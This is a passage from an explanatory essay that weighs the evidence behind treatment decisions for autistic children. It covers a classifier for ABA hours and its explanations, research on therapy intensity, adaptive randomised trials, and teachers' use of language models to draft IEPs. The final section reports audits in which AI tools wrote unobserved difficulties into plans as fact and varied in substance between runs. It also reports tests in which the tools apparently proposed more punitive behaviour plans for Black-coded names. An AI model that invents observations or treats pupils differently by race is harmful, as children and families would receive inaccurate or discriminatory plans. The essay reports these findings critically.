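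Patients with mild autism were more likely to have a comprehensive plan than patients with severe autism. The mild group may have been younger, which would explain part of the difference, but the paper gives no breakdown by age and severity together. Recorded severity is also a rough guide to what a child needs. Still, these figures are evidence against assuming that the children with the most hours had the greatest difficulties.

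The insurer's influence on the label can also make the ranking misleading. If an insurer refuses more than 20 hours to children over eight, those children enter the records with focused plans, whatever their analysts wanted. The model has no feature for the insurer, so it would learn the rule through age and rank age as an important reason. A clinician would naturally read that as a fact about child development.

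Past hours are the most doubtful of the three leading features. A child who had 30 hours a week last year may get 30 again because he still needs them, because his new analyst copied the old number, because his insurer finds it easier to renew a plan than to change it, or because his parents arranged their jobs around the schedule. The Shapley value would be the same in each case. If clinics adopted the software, the hours it recommended one year would also appear as past hours on the next year's form, which could raise the next recommendation.

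Owen's analyst could at least use a counterfactual test to see how much this matters for him, by changing his past hours from 0 to 30 and checking whether the recommendation changes from "focused" to "comprehensive". If it does, the recommendation depends on his treatment history, and she can ask whether his past hours were appropriate.

### When several features carry the same information

Bathing, toileting, schooling and age tend to change together as a child grows up. When features are correlated like this, the credit each one gets for the prediction depends on choices that have nothing to do with the child.

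Suppose a model starts from 0.28. It adds 0.20 if a child cannot bathe alone or cannot use the toilet alone, with nothing extra if both are true. It adds a further 0.12 for a child who has had many hours of ABA in the past. All three are true of one child, so his output is 0.60. To keep the arithmetic simple, a hidden answer counts as "no". Here are three sensible ways of measuring how much each feature mattered:

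| | Rise when only this feature is revealed | Fall when only this feature is hidden | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot bathe alone | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Cannot use the toilet alone | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Many past hours | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

When each answer is added alone to an empty form, the two self-care skills, bathing and toileting, matter most. When the software instead hides one answer at a time from a completed form, neither skill seems to matter, because the other is enough to keep the output the same. Past hours rank first by Shapley value. But if the developers had left the toileting question off the form, bathing would rank first with a Shapley value of 0.20, even though the child and his output of 0.60 would be the same.

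Forta's model includes both bathing and toileting. The team removed one feature from any pair with a correlation above 0.85, but both features in a pair at 0.80 could stay and split the credit. When the team removed a feature, the one it kept may have received credit for both. Maharjan and colleagues also found that sets of 12 to 30 features predicted about equally well, and they chose 30 to give the model as much information as possible. That choice is reasonable, but they could have dropped 18 of the 30 possible reasons with little loss of accuracy, and the ranking would then have looked different.

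Such disagreements have also appeared with real data in education. For the thesis *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), Vinitra Swamy trained models on the records of students in online courses, then applied five explanation methods to the same students and models. The methods disagreed systematically. Education specialists found the explanations useful for deciding what to do but could not agree on which ones to trust.

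The five methods could disagree without any of them being wrong, since each may measure something slightly different, as the table above suggests. LIME, another popular method, measures something different again. It makes many small changes to one person's data, records the model's outputs and fits a simple weighted sum to them. But someone who sees a single list headed "reasons" can't tell that another method would have produced a different list. The disagreement over Owen's hours might well be milder, because Forta's small trees are much simpler than Swamy's deep neural networks. It would be easy to check by running two or three methods on the same child and showing the analyst where they differ.

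Swamy's response was mostly to design models whose workings people can follow directly, rather than explain complicated models after the fact. Forta's study doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost by doing that here. The guideline formula was simple enough to read and performed clearly worse, but it used a limited set of factors. The researchers did not try an equally simple formula with their own best 12 features. If it had come close to the classifier, an analyst could read the weights directly and would not need Shapley values.

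### Whether surplus hours do any good

In ten of its 14 errors, the classifier predicted a more intensive plan than the patient actually had. This was partly because Maharjan and colleagues deliberately chose a cut-off that would miss few comprehensive cases. They reasoned that too little therapy could hold back a child's progress, while too much "would not diminish the benefits of ABA treatment". They accept that surplus hours use up scarce staff, and their introduction mentions the expense and the strain on families. Still, a company that provides the hours stands to benefit from this argument.

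The paper cites two 2009 articles by Doreen Granpeesheh and colleagues as evidence. One of their findings, described in Linstead, Dixon and colleagues (2017), *An evaluation of the effects of intensity and duration on outcomes*, was that children who had more hours and started younger mastered more objectives. But a child with twice the teaching time has more opportunity to master objectives, and the staff who teach the objectives usually write them too. Mastering more objectives also doesn't necessarily mean that a child does better at home or in class.

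The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, traces the target of 40 hours of therapy a week to a 1987 study by the psychologist Ole Ivar Lovaas. He reported that 9 of 19 children reached "normal" functioning with that much therapy, while 10 hours a week brought only small benefits. Small controlled trials did not fully reproduce the result.

In 2024 Sandbank and colleagues published a much broader test in *JAMA Pediatrics*. They recorded the daily hours, the length of treatment in days and the total amount of therapy in 144 studies of therapies for young autistic children, 48 of them behavioural. They found no clear association between the amount of therapy and the size of the reported effects for any type of therapy, and concluded that the results did not support "the assertion that intervention effects increase with increasing amounts of intervention". Witchey relies on this study to argue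 that insurers should stop treating high hours as a default.

The most detailed reply from the other side, CASP's *Evidence About ABA Treatment for Young Children with Autism*, objects that only a third of the behavioural studies involved comprehensive ABA. A focused programme might teach one skill in a few hours and show a large effect on that skill. A comprehensive programme attempts far more and might show a smaller effect on a broad test. If an analysis pools the two, long hours can look useless even if they help within comprehensive programmes. This is a serious objection, as is CASP's complaint that some of the outcomes measured caregivers' behaviour rather than children's.

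Another of CASP's objections is weaker. Sandbank and colleagues said they left out several trials of comprehensive ABA because the amount and type of therapy varied together. CASP responds that in several of these trials both groups had the same high number of hours. That may well be a fair criticism of the stated reason, but a trial in which everyone has the same hours compares two kinds of therapy and cannot by itself show that more hours are better.

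CASP also cites a reanalysis of the Sandbank data by Frazier and colleagues, who found that more therapy was associated with better outcomes once they accounted for the children's IQ. This is plausible, because if clinicians give more hours to children with greater difficulties, and those children progress more slowly on standard tests, an unadjusted comparison will hide any benefit of the hours. However, the adjustment can only account for differences that were measured. Families who manage 35 hours a week may also have more money, more flexible jobs or more energy for practice at home.

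The same caution applies to a study that defenders of long hours dislike. Catalight's *Study Finds More Treatment Hours for Autistic Children May Not Lead to Better Outcomes* (2026) announced an analysis of 725 autistic children in ordinary community ABA over one year, conducted by Catalight's own researchers, Samelson and colleagues. Children with more hours met more of their goals. But more hours predicted slower progress on measures of adaptive behaviour and communication, according to the abstract in Behaviorist Book Club's *Dosage in Applied Behavior Analysis*. Dangerous behaviour fell over the year regardless of hours.

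Catalight says that the children with more hours tended to start with weaker skills. They might have progressed slowly on any schedule, so the results don't show that the extra hours held them back. The contrast between the two measures suggests that the mastered objectives in the older research are a poor guide to a child's broader progress. Catalight also warns that clinicians can write goals that are very easy or almost impossible to reach.

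CASP's most persuasive argument concerns a study by Ostrovsky and colleagues, which reported that 178 clients of one provider improved regardless of their hours. The clients averaged less than seven hours a week of direct therapy, and the study compared those above roughly ten hours with those below. The result may apply to light schedules, but it has no bearing on whether 35 hours are better than 20.

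A randomised trial comes closest to Forta's question, because it compared 15 hours of therapy a week with 25, which fall on either side of the line between focused and comprehensive plans. Random assignment should have kept IQ and family circumstances similar between the groups. The trial also compared two styles of therapy. Neither the hours nor the style made an overall difference to any of its four outcomes. The Association for Science in Autism Treatment (ASAT), which favours intensive behavioural treatment, attributes this to low levels of staff training and supervision in the behavioural group. It also notes that at one site, 25 hours reduced the severity of autism symptoms more than 15 did. Poor delivery could hide a benefit, but a difference in one of several outcomes at a single site could also arise by chance. The trial did not test the 30 to 40 hours that CASP recommends.

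CASP bases that recommendation largely on a meta-analysis by Eldevik and colleagues, which used data on individual children, including more than 340 who had received comprehensive ABA. It found that higher intensity was associated with better outcomes. From this and earlier research, CASP concludes that young children should have 30 to 40 hours whenever possible, partly because nobody can predict exactly how a particular child will respond. If that is right, an intake form cannot show which children will benefit from the longer schedule. Practice at Forta is far from the recommendation, with more than half of the children under five on focused plans. The model learned from those decisions, so it would recommend focused therapy for many young children whom CASP would put on 30 hours or more.

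None of this research shows that a few surplus hours make ABA less effective, so Maharjan and colleagues may be right about that. They go further in their abstract, saying that patients with too intensive a plan would still get "a therapeutic benefit". That is true of the therapy as a whole, but a family can't infer from it what the added hours would achieve. If the software moved Owen from 15 hours a week to 30, he would spend 390 more hours in therapy over a six-month plan. The best trial evidence here gives his parents little reason to expect much from the first ten added hours a week. For the last five, they would be relying on studies in which the children with more hours may have differed from the others from the start.

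## Rules for changing treatment drawn from randomised trials

Owen's analyst will have to review his therapy every few months, and her hardest decision may be what to do if he has made little progress. She could learn from Forta's classifier only what clinicians tended to prescribe. Another approach is to write the plan as a rule that sets in advance what counts as progress and how treatment will change if the child doesn't make it, and then to test that rule in a randomised trial. She could then base a change in Owen's treatment on a trial result that she can look up.

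Following a rule for changing treatment is not enough to show whether the changes help if nobody randomises the treatment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Fast Track, a prevention programme for children who showed behaviour problems in kindergarten. At the end of each semester, a counsellor answered six questions about how the family was coping, and the total score determined the number of home visits in the next semester. Because the number of visits partly reflected how much a family was already struggling, simply comparing families with many and few visits has the same problem as the research on therapy hours.

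### Randomising children twice

In a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, researchers randomly assign each child a starting treatment. After a fixed period, they check each child's progress and randomly assign some or all of the children again, this time to options that depend on whether the child is doing well or badly.

Two separate trials could not replace this design, because the first treatment can change how well the second works. In a trial of children with ADHD, Pelham (2016) found that parents attended behavioural training much more reliably when it came first than when it followed medication. Starting with behavioural treatment also produced better results overall.

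*Communication Interventions for Minimally Verbal Children With Autism* (Kasari, Kaiser and colleagues, 2014) used the design with 61 autistic children aged 5 to 8. The children had already had about two years of therapy or more, and nearly all used fewer than 20 different words in 20 minutes of play. All received naturalistic therapy, in which the therapist joined the child's play, responded to any attempt to communicate and modelled slightly longer phrases. Half were also assigned a speech-generating device, such as an iPad that speaks a word when someone touches its symbol. The therapist used the device for at least half of the language she modelled.

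Each child had two one-hour sessions a week for 12 weeks. The researchers then compared 14 measures with the child's starting values. Seven came from a play session with an assessor who did not know the child's treatment, and the same seven came from a therapy session. The seven included the number of different words, the length of utterances and the number of comments. A child who had changed by at least 25 per cent on seven or more of the 14 counted as an early responder and continued as before.

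The others were slow responders. Those who had started with the device moved to three sessions a week. The researchers randomised those from the speech-only group again, either to a third weekly session or to the device. The second stage also lasted 12 weeks, and parents now learned the methods too.

The main outcome was the number of spontaneous communicative utterances, such as unprompted comments and requests, that a child made in a 20-minute play session. The children averaged about 29 at the start.

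| | Device from the start | Speech alone at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Week 12 | 54.4 | 35.3 |
| Week 24, end of treatment | 61.9 | 40.3 |
| Week 36, follow-up | 52.7 | 45.4 |

The difference at week 24 was 21.6 utterances, with a 95 per cent interval of 10.7 to 32.4. The device group still had an advantage when the researchers counted only spoken utterances, which made up about 92 per cent of that group's total. This matters because parents sometimes fear that a device will replace speech. By week 36, when a quarter of the children had left the study, the difference had shrunk to 7.3 utterances, with an interval that included zero.

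### A decision rule and its value

A decision rule assigns a treatment to each possible state of a child's record. Its value is the average outcome to expect if every child in the population were treated by it:

V(d) = E[Y(d)]

Here d is the rule, Y(d) is a child's outcome under that rule, and E means the average over all children. Of the three rules in the trial, one began with the device and two began with speech alone.

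A plain average of the children whose treatment fit a rule gives the wrong estimate of the rule's value. Suppose 40 children start with speech alone. Of these, 24 respond early and end with 50 utterances on average. The other 16 respond slowly, and 8 of them, chosen at random, get the device and end with 30 on average. All 24 early responders fit the rule "start with speech, add the device if progress is slow", but only 8 of the 16 slow responders do. These 32 children average 45 utterances, which is too high an estimate because it leaves out half of the slow responders.

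The remedy is to weight each child by 1 divided by the probability of the treatments he received. An early responder had a 1 in 2 chance of starting with speech, so he counts twice. A slow responder had a 1 in 2 chance at each of two randomisations, so he counts four times:

(24 × 2 × 50 + 8 × 4 × 30) / (24 × 2 + 8 × 4) = 42

Kasari and colleagues used the same weights of 2 and 4. They estimated 58.5 utterances at week 24 for the rule that began with the device, and 42.7 and 39.6 for the two that began with speech alone. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which of the two lower figures is for adding the device later and which is for adding a session, but the difference between the two figures was well within the margin of error.

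A clinician could read the best rule like this:

> An autistic child aged 5 to 8 who uses fewer than 20 different words in 20 minutes of play starts with two hours a week of play-based communication therapy, with a speech-generating device from the first session. If at least seven of the 14 measures have improved by 25 per cent from the child's starting values at week 12, therapy continues unchanged. Otherwise, it increases to three hours a week. At week 24, the child is expected to make about 58 communicative utterances in 20 minutes (95 per cent interval 47 to 70), compared with about 40 if therapy begins without the device.

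Owen's analyst can quickly check whether the rule covers him, though she would have to count his words because he already uses two-word phrases. She can also do a counterfactual test in her head, because a child who improves on six measures gets the third hour but one who improves on seven does not.

But the trial tested only part of this rule. Every slow responder who had started with the device got the third hour, so there were no similar children without it to compare them with. Going by the response rates, there were only about seven of these children. If Owen's parents ask why he needs another hour, it would be false to say that a trial showed it helps. The trial supports starting with the device, but the extra hour was the researchers' reasonable guess.

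The trial also did not test the 25 per cent threshold or the choice of week 12. A percentage is a rough measure for children who start with very little. A child who goes from four comments to five meets the threshold, while one who goes from 40 to 48 does not. *Community Based Adaptive Autism Intervention for Toddlers*, a registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes a trial in New York that does test the timing, by randomising whether staff check a toddler's response after 6 weeks or 12.

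### Eight rules in a larger trial

*Adaptive Intervention for School-Age, Minimally Verbal Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Kasari, Shire and colleagues, 2025) used the design in schools with 194 children. It compared discrete trial training, the highly structured method, with the naturalistic therapy from 2014 as the starting treatment. After six weeks the therapist rated each child's improvement on a seven-point scale, which a clinic could do far more easily than transcribing play sessions for 14 measures. Early responders were then randomly assigned to continue unchanged or to add parent training, and slower responders to continue unchanged or to receive both therapies combined. With two starting treatments and two options for each group of responders, the trial contained eight possible rules.

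The choice of starting treatment made little difference to the number of utterances. Children began with about 11 utterances in a 21-minute session. At week 16, those who had started with discrete trial training averaged 16.6 and those who had started with the naturalistic treatment averaged 14.5. The interval around that difference ran from 6.2 utterances in favour of discrete trial training to 2.0 in favour of the naturalistic treatment. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference under 13 utterances would not matter clinically, so this is good evidence that neither starting treatment had a large advantage on this outcome.

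The rule with the highest value began with discrete trial training, added parent training for early responders and combined the therapies for slower responders. Its value was 18.9 utterances, against 12.1 for the lowest, and the interval for that difference just included zero. The rule the researchers had expected to do best ranked seventh of the eight. The highest of eight uncertain estimates tends to be too high by chance, so 18.9 is probably an overestimate. Kasari and colleagues describe the differences as modest and their guidance for clinicians as preliminary.

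The ranking also depended on the outcome. The rule that came last for utterances was the best for time spent in shared play that the children had started themselves, at 36 per cent of the session compared with 25 per cent for the worst rule on that measure. Anyone recommending the "best" rule for Owen should therefore name the outcome, since his parents might care more about whether he invites them to play than about how many comments he makes. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2025) gives an example from depression in which changing the final outcome led to different conclusions about treatment. It advises researchers to settle the outcome with doctors and to state what they mean by "optimal". For a child's plan, the family should have a say in choosing the outcome too.

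This trial did not test the speech-generating device in any of its eight rules, so it did not repeat the clearest result from 2014. PRISM, a trial of preschoolers, may add some evidence. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *PRISM Intervention Study*, slow responders get either twice the hours of their first therapy or a combined treatment that can include a device. The target is 140 children, and the registry lists the trial as active but gives no results.

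### Which children benefit from which treatment

Most of these rules adapt treatment to a child's progress. Families would also like to know which treatment suits their child before it starts. For that, researchers need a treatment-effect modifier, a characteristic that changes how much better one treatment is than another. A characteristic can predict progress without being a modifier. If children who understand more words gain 20 utterances under either therapy and the rest gain 5, word understanding predicts the gain but doesn't help in choosing a therapy. It would be a modifier if children who understand more words did better with one therapy and the rest did better with the other.

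Kasari, Shire and colleagues (2023), in *Spoken language outcomes in limited language preschoolers with autism*, randomised 164 children to discrete trial training or JASPER, a naturalistic therapy that was also part of the blend used in 2014. They looked for characteristics of the children that affected how well each treatment worked. Both groups gained about six months of language in six months, with no difference on the main outcome. The researchers report that children who already showed or pointed things out to others gained more from JASPER, as did children who understood more language.

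Those advantages were in joint attention and shared play, and neither finding showed that one therapy would teach a particular child more speech. The effect of language understanding was small and appeared only between the end of treatment and the follow-up. The researchers also examined many outcomes, so a few differences could arise by chance. An analyst might reasonably use the findings to choose between two therapies the family likes equally, but they are too weak to justify overriding a family's preference.

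Modifiers are hard to detect in small trials. To test one, researchers estimate the treatment effect separately in two groups and subtract. If each group contains half the children, each estimate has a margin of error about 1.4 times that of the whole trial's estimate, and the difference between the two has a margin twice that of the whole trial's estimate. Estimating the difference as precisely as the overall effect would therefore take four times as many children.

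In the 2025 trial, the difference between the two starting treatments had a margin of error of about 4 utterances. Comparing that difference between two equal groups of children would raise the margin to about 8, which is more than the difference between the best and worst of the eight rules. The 2014 trial needed 97 children to detect a moderate treatment effect and recruited 61. Detecting a characteristic that changed the treatment effect by the same amount would have required nearly 400 children.

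A test that finds no modifier in such a trial is therefore weak evidence that all children respond alike. Van Vogt, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of causal forests to randomised controlled trial data*, note that even a statistically significant modifier may not give doctors usable groups, particularly when it is a continuous measure. An analysis might show that children with larger vocabularies benefit less from a device, without showing at how many words Owen should stop using one.

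### Learning a rule from the data

Researchers can also let an algorithm search trial data for a more detailed rule. Q-learning does this by working backwards from the last decision. In the notation of *Optimising dynamic treatment regimens using sequential multiple assignment randomised trials data*, simplified here to a single final outcome, the two steps are:

Q₂(H₂, A₂) = E[Y | H₂, A₂]

Q₁(H₁, A₁) = E[max Q₂(H₂, a₂) | H₁, A₁]

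H is everything known about the child at that point, A is the treatment and Y is the final outcome. The "max" is over the treatments a₂ available at the second decision.

Suppose a regression on the slow responders, using the number of different words w that each child said at week 12, gives these predictions for the final number of utterances:

third weekly session: 20 + 2w

speech-generating device: 32 + w

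For a child with 5 words, the predictions are 30 with the extra session and 37 with the device, so the device is better. For a child with 20 words, they are 60 with the session and 52 with the device, so the session is better. The predictions are equal at 12 words, so the second half of the rule becomes "if progress is slow, add the device for a child with fewer than 12 words and an extra session for a child with more".

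The algorithm then returns to the first decision. For each slow responder, it uses the outcome predicted under the better follow-up option, regardless of which one the child received, and compares the starting treatments using these predictions. This comparison can favour a starting treatment that looks poor at the first check but prepares the child for what follows. This may have happened in 2025, when discrete trial training produced somewhat fewer early responders at week 6 but was the first step of the highest-valued rule.

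The result is easy to read, but its cut-off depends on the two straight lines. If the true relationship is curved, 12 words may be the wrong cut-off. *Robust Hybrid Learning for Estimating Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimens* (2016) warns that Q-learning can perform poorly when such assumptions are wrong. It cites simulations in which searching directly for the best rule worked better, especially with small samples and many characteristics.

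A short decision tree is another option. The algorithm tries dividing the children in different ways, such as by age or vocabulary, and keeps the division where the treatment effects in the two groups differ most. Without a safeguard, it would find large differences that are due only to chance. *Utilising causal inference methods to estimate effects and strategise interventions* describes the usual safeguard, which is to build the tree on half of the data and estimate the effects on the other half. With the 61 children from 2014, that would leave about 30 for each step.

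Causal forests, which are larger collections of such trees, can also find no clear differences in who benefits. *Causal Forests in Practice* applied one to a Canadian trial of healthy food subsidies. The forest's predictions varied from person to person, but a check showed that the people it predicted would benefit most did not clearly differ from the rest. If a clinic showed each family its own predicted benefit from such a model, the differences between families could easily be noise.

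Uses of these methods for developmental disorders still seem to be mostly demonstrations and plans. Statisticians have run Q-learning on data from Pelham's ADHD trial to illustrate the technique. Kasari and colleagues plan to examine whether a child's play and gestures should guide the choice of first treatment, and parents' expectations the second. Other recent trials are too small to support an extensive search for treatment rules. *Sequencing Stimulant Medication and Behavioral Parent Training in Multiplex ADHD Families* (2025) reports on 35 mother-child pairs divided among four treatment sequences. Parent training followed by medication for the mother looked most promising, but with about nine pairs per sequence, the researchers called for a full trial.

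### Models that people can read

A reviewer can follow the trial rules and the short trees all the way from the child's record to the recommendation. She needs no second method to explain them, so she avoids disagreements between attribution methods, such as those Swamy found. Mistakes are also easier to spot. For example, anyone who reads "25 per cent on seven of 14 measures" can ask what happens to a child who starts at zero.

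A readable rule does not necessarily help children. A developer could train a two-question tree on Forta's records that Owen's analyst would understand completely, but it would still only predict prescriptions. The similar-case method of Kohli and colleagues is also fairly easy to follow and has the same limitation. The 2014 trial adds a comparison between children whose treatments were assigned by chance, and a complicated model could use that evidence too.

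The most serious objection to relying on tested rules is that so few exist. *Interventions to Promote Communication in Minimally Verbal Autistic Children*, a systematic review, still describes the number of studies as modest. The Kasari trials cover communication in children who speak very little and who received two to five hours of study therapy a week. They provide no rule for Owen's outbursts over trains or for choosing between 15 and 30 hours of ABA, and they cannot settle whether anyone should teach him to keep his hands still.

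The rules are also coarse, since two slow responders with quite different difficulties get the same third hour. At present there is very little good evidence on how to treat the two children differently, though such evidence would be a strong reason to use a more complex model. A model that separated them using 61 or even 194 records would probably be fitting chance patterns in the sample. Coarse rules are used elsewhere in medicine. *Evaluation of clinical utility in emulated clinical trials* gives the example of rabies guidelines, which base treatment on the kind of contact a person had with the animal.

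A rule can also have a high average result even if some children do badly. If one rule brings every child to 40 utterances, and another brings half of them to 80 and leaves the rest at 10, the second has the higher average, 45 against 40. *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) proposes choosing rules by the results of the patients who respond least, while limiting the risks of treatment. This approach is attractive for children who have already had years of therapy with little result, but it would again require larger trials, because the lower end of the results is harder to estimate than the average.

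For a child who meets the 2014 trial's entry criteria, the evidence is good enough to make the device the default from the start and to expect clinicians to give a reason for leaving it out. Clinicians have more room to depart from the later steps. If Owen qualified, progressed slowly and was already worn out by his 20 hours of ABA, his analyst could decline the third hour without contradicting the trial's findings.

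## Education and behaviour plans written by language models

Tested rules cover very few of the decisions in Owen's school plans, but his teachers still have to write the plans. Many American teachers now start from a language model's draft. *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns* (Blad, 2025) reports that 57 per cent of special education teachers used AI in the 2024-25 school year to help with IEPs or Section 504 plans, which list classroom adjustments for pupils with disabilities, up from 39 per cent a year earlier. Both figures come from polling for *From Personalized to Programmed* (2025), a report by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit organisation that researches technology and civil rights.

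Teachers used AI for parts of the work more often than for the whole plan:

| Use of AI in 2024-25 | Share of special education teachers |
|---|---|
| Finding trends in a pupil's progress, to help set goals | 31% |
| Summarising plans | 30% |
| Choosing accommodations | 28% |
| Writing only the narrative part of a plan | 21% |
| Writing a plan in full | 15% (8% a year earlier) |

NPR's *Overworked and understaffed* describes the teachers in the last row as "relying entirely on AI". That may overstate their reliance, since a teacher who asks for a complete draft can still rewrite half of it. The sample was also fairly small. K-12 Dive reports that it included 275 special education teachers, which gives a margin of error of up to six points. CDT polled only teachers in grades 6 to 12, so the results don't cover kindergarten teachers like Owen's.

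Teachers use language models to write IEPs mainly to save time. Casey Celeste, a teacher interviewed for Edutopia's *Staying Human While Using AI for IEPs* (2026), used to need four to six hours for a solid IEP and says ChatGPT has cut that by more than half. Mary Acebu, who teaches in California, told NPR that three or four goals used to take her about 45 minutes, partly because she had to find the matching state standards in a binder. She now uses chatbots loaded with those standards and checks everything they produce. Peetz Stephens (2026), in *How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time*, reports a similar saving for a whole district. Celeste and Acebu are keen users, so other teachers may save less.

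The plans that these drafts replace were often poor. Blad notes that teachers have for years used software that lets them insert ready-made goals from a menu. Olivia Coleman, a researcher at the University of Central Florida, is reviewing 1,100 IEPs written before chatbots were available, and she can often tell that one teacher wrote a group of them because the same phrases and objectives recur. A fair test of AI drafts should compare them with plans like those as well as with the plan an expert would write with ample time.

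### What the writing studies measured

Much of the favourable evidence comes from small trials. Rakap and Balikci (2024), in *Enhancing IEP Goal Development for Preschoolers with Autism*, randomly assigned 30 teachers of autistic preschoolers to write IEP goals with or without ChatGPT. All the teachers received written guidelines on SMART (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) goals. The ChatGPT group also received a handout on using the chatbot to write goals, so the trial tested the chatbot and the handout together. This group wrote significantly better goals. Rakap (2024), in *Chatting with GPT*, also found a benefit among 22 novice teachers who wrote goals for five autistic children.

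*Enhancing IEP Design in Inclusive Primary Settings Through ChatGPT* (Giaouri and Charisi, 2025), a Greek study, compared three teachers who used the chatbot with three who did not. The study is too small to add much evidence on quality, but the teachers with ChatGPT wrote 271 goals and the others wrote 97, with no significant difference in preparation time. If the extra goals end up in the plans, somebody has to check and teach each one.

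Rakap's trial and the Greek study scored goals with the same instrument, which has ten yes-or-no items. Two items cover whether the skill is useful in daily life, and three cover whether it applies across settings, people and materials. Another two cover whether teachers and families can teach it in ordinary routines and understand the wording, and the last three cover whether the skill is measurable. A high score therefore reflects more than good wording, but most of the items concern how the goal is written and how widely it applies.

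Owen's still-hands goal would score well on this instrument. It names a behaviour, a situation and a duration, it applies in any classroom, and staff could work on it during group time. A rater might give it eight out of ten, withholding one point because nobody else would have to keep still for Owen if he couldn't, and another because the skill does little for his independence. The goal of asking for more time with a card might score ten, but the two-point gap does not measure how differently the two goals would affect his life. Neither score would change if the goals were in another child's plan.

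In the trial of preschool teachers, those who used ChatGPT also wrote a higher proportion of goals about communication, social skills, movement and the senses, and self-care, while the control group wrote more about behaviour and early academic skills. This difference might be good for Owen, because learning to ask for his trains matters more than learning to count them. But textbooks also list communication, social and sensory difficulties under autism, so a model that knew only the diagnosis might well suggest the same areas. We cannot tell from the quality scores whether these goals came from the teachers' knowledge of the children or from the diagnosis.

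In a larger comparison, Danielle Waterfield of the University of Virginia, working with Coleman, asked 56 experienced special education teachers to write goals from a pupil's profile and then draft goals from the same profile with ChatGPT. The two sets showed no statistically significant difference in ratings on six dimensions, including clarity, measurability and timeliness. Edutopia quotes the researchers' conclusion that ChatGPT can reduce teachers' workload "without compromising the quality of IEP goals".

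This conclusion is stronger than the result. Suppose that raters use a five-point scale, that the ChatGPT goals average 0.2 points lower, and that the difference varies from teacher to teacher with a standard deviation of 1 point. The margin of error for 56 teachers is then

1.96 × 1 / √56 ≈ 0.26

and the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.46 points worse to 0.06 points better. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant. It also includes a loss of nearly half a point, which a school might care about. To show that two methods are equally good, researchers have to decide in advance how small a difference would not matter, say 0.3 points, and then find that the whole interval lies within that limit. Kasari and colleagues did something like this in their 2025 trial when they fixed 13 utterances as the smallest difference that would matter clinically.

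The order of the tasks may also have helped ChatGPT. Teachers who had just written their own goals for a pupil had already decided what he needed, and they could have put some of that thinking into their prompts. Celeste similarly starts by typing in everything she knows about a child except the name, rather than just "five-year-old boy with autism".

### Plans from a few lines of text

The unfavourable evidence comes mostly from tests of tools that turn a short description of a pupil into a plan within seconds. Foo Law Lab's *Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students*, a 2025 audit from Georgetown University, examined the public demonstrations of two such tools, MagicSchool and Playground IEP.

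The auditors entered many descriptions more than once and never got the same plan twice. The software usually picks each token partly at random from the likely ones, and one early pick can change the rest of the plan.

Differences in wording do no harm by themselves, but the plans in the audit's example also differed in substance. The auditors described a ten-year-old Jewish pupil with ADHD and ran the description several times through Playground IEP. Two of the plans made practically the same provision, giving the pupil time or space for prayer and allowing religious holidays. Another plan left this out and instead assigned the pupil to a monthly discussion group to "explore Jewish traditions" with classmates. A family could reasonably object to that as a treatment for ADHD. The audit does not count how often repeated plans differed in substance, which would be more useful than the finding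 that no two texts matched. Two teachers would also write different plans, but each could be asked what she had observed in the child.

Invented details are a more serious fault. When the auditors left out necessary information, Playground IEP's output sometimes included a stated assumption, such as that the pupil was in fifth grade and working on self-regulation. It also named one anonymous teenager "Jordan". These mistakes are odd enough to catch easily, but MagicSchool's were harder to notice. When told that a pupil had autism, it wrote social communication problems, sensory problems and difficulty with transitions into the plan as though somebody had observed them. Owen does struggle when an activity ends, so his teacher might be impressed by how well the draft described him, even though the same sentence would have appeared for a boy who had no such trouble.

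Most of the plans from both products also set success at 80 per cent, whatever the skill. According to the audit, people do this too. Owen's plan has two such targets, using his card on 8 of 10 occasions and putting on his coat and shoes on 4 of 5 mornings. An 80 per cent target may be sensible for the card, but it would be alarmingly low for stopping at the kerb before crossing a road, and it leaves little room for improvement in a skill he already manages three times in four. A plan should give a reason for its target, starting from what the child does now.

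Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers not to use such tools to generate IEPs or behaviour plans at all. The organisation, a non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, argues that these documents need information from several sources over a long period, while the tools work from very little. This is a good objection to one-line prompts, but it is weaker when a teacher supplies a term's worth of observations, and the writing studies suggest that her draft may be quite usable. However, the same product accepts both kinds of prompt, and the plans may look equally professional.

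### Telling bias from chance

Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* describes how Common Sense Media also tested whether a pupil's name affects a behaviour plan. The testers wrote one prompt about a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively, and ran it 50 times with names that Americans tend to associate with white people and 50 times with names they associate with Black people. Half the names were girls' and half were boys'. The testers used MagicSchool's behaviour suggestions and a Gemini shortcut in Google Classroom.

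Plans for the Black-coded names recommended more punitive and less supportive measures than plans for the white-coded names. For "Annie", Gemini proposed calm, non-escalating responses and consistent positive reinforcement. For "Lakeesha", it proposed immediate responses to aggression and reinforcement of desired behaviour. For "Kareem", it proposed clear expectations and replacement behaviours but did not mention reinforcement.

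Google and MagicSchool both said they could not reproduce the finding. Google nevertheless switched off the shortcut while it did more testing, and MagicSchool said it was working with Common Sense Media to improve its detection of bias. MagicSchool also tells teachers not to enter pupils' names. This helps protect privacy and would remove this route to bias, but the description can still include pronouns, religion or the language a family speaks at home.

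The three examples prove nothing by themselves, because the tools give different plans even when the name stays the same. Some invented numbers show how little a single pair can establish. Imagine an unbiased tool that leaves positive reinforcement out of 30 per cent of its plans, whatever the name. If a tester requests one plan for Annie and one for Lakeesha, the chance that only Lakeesha's lacks reinforcement is

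0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21

so about one test in five would make this tool look biased against her. Now imagine a tool that really is biased and leaves reinforcement out of 20 per cent of plans for white-coded names and 40 per cent for Black-coded names. The chance of the same result is 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32. The suspicious pair is only about one and a half times as likely from the biased tool as from the fair one. And the biased tool would produce the reverse pair, in which only Annie misses out, 12 per cent of the time.

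Repeated runs can separate the two. With 50 plans for each group, the biased tool would on average leave reinforcement out of 10 plans for white-coded names and 20 for Black-coded names. The margin of error for the difference is

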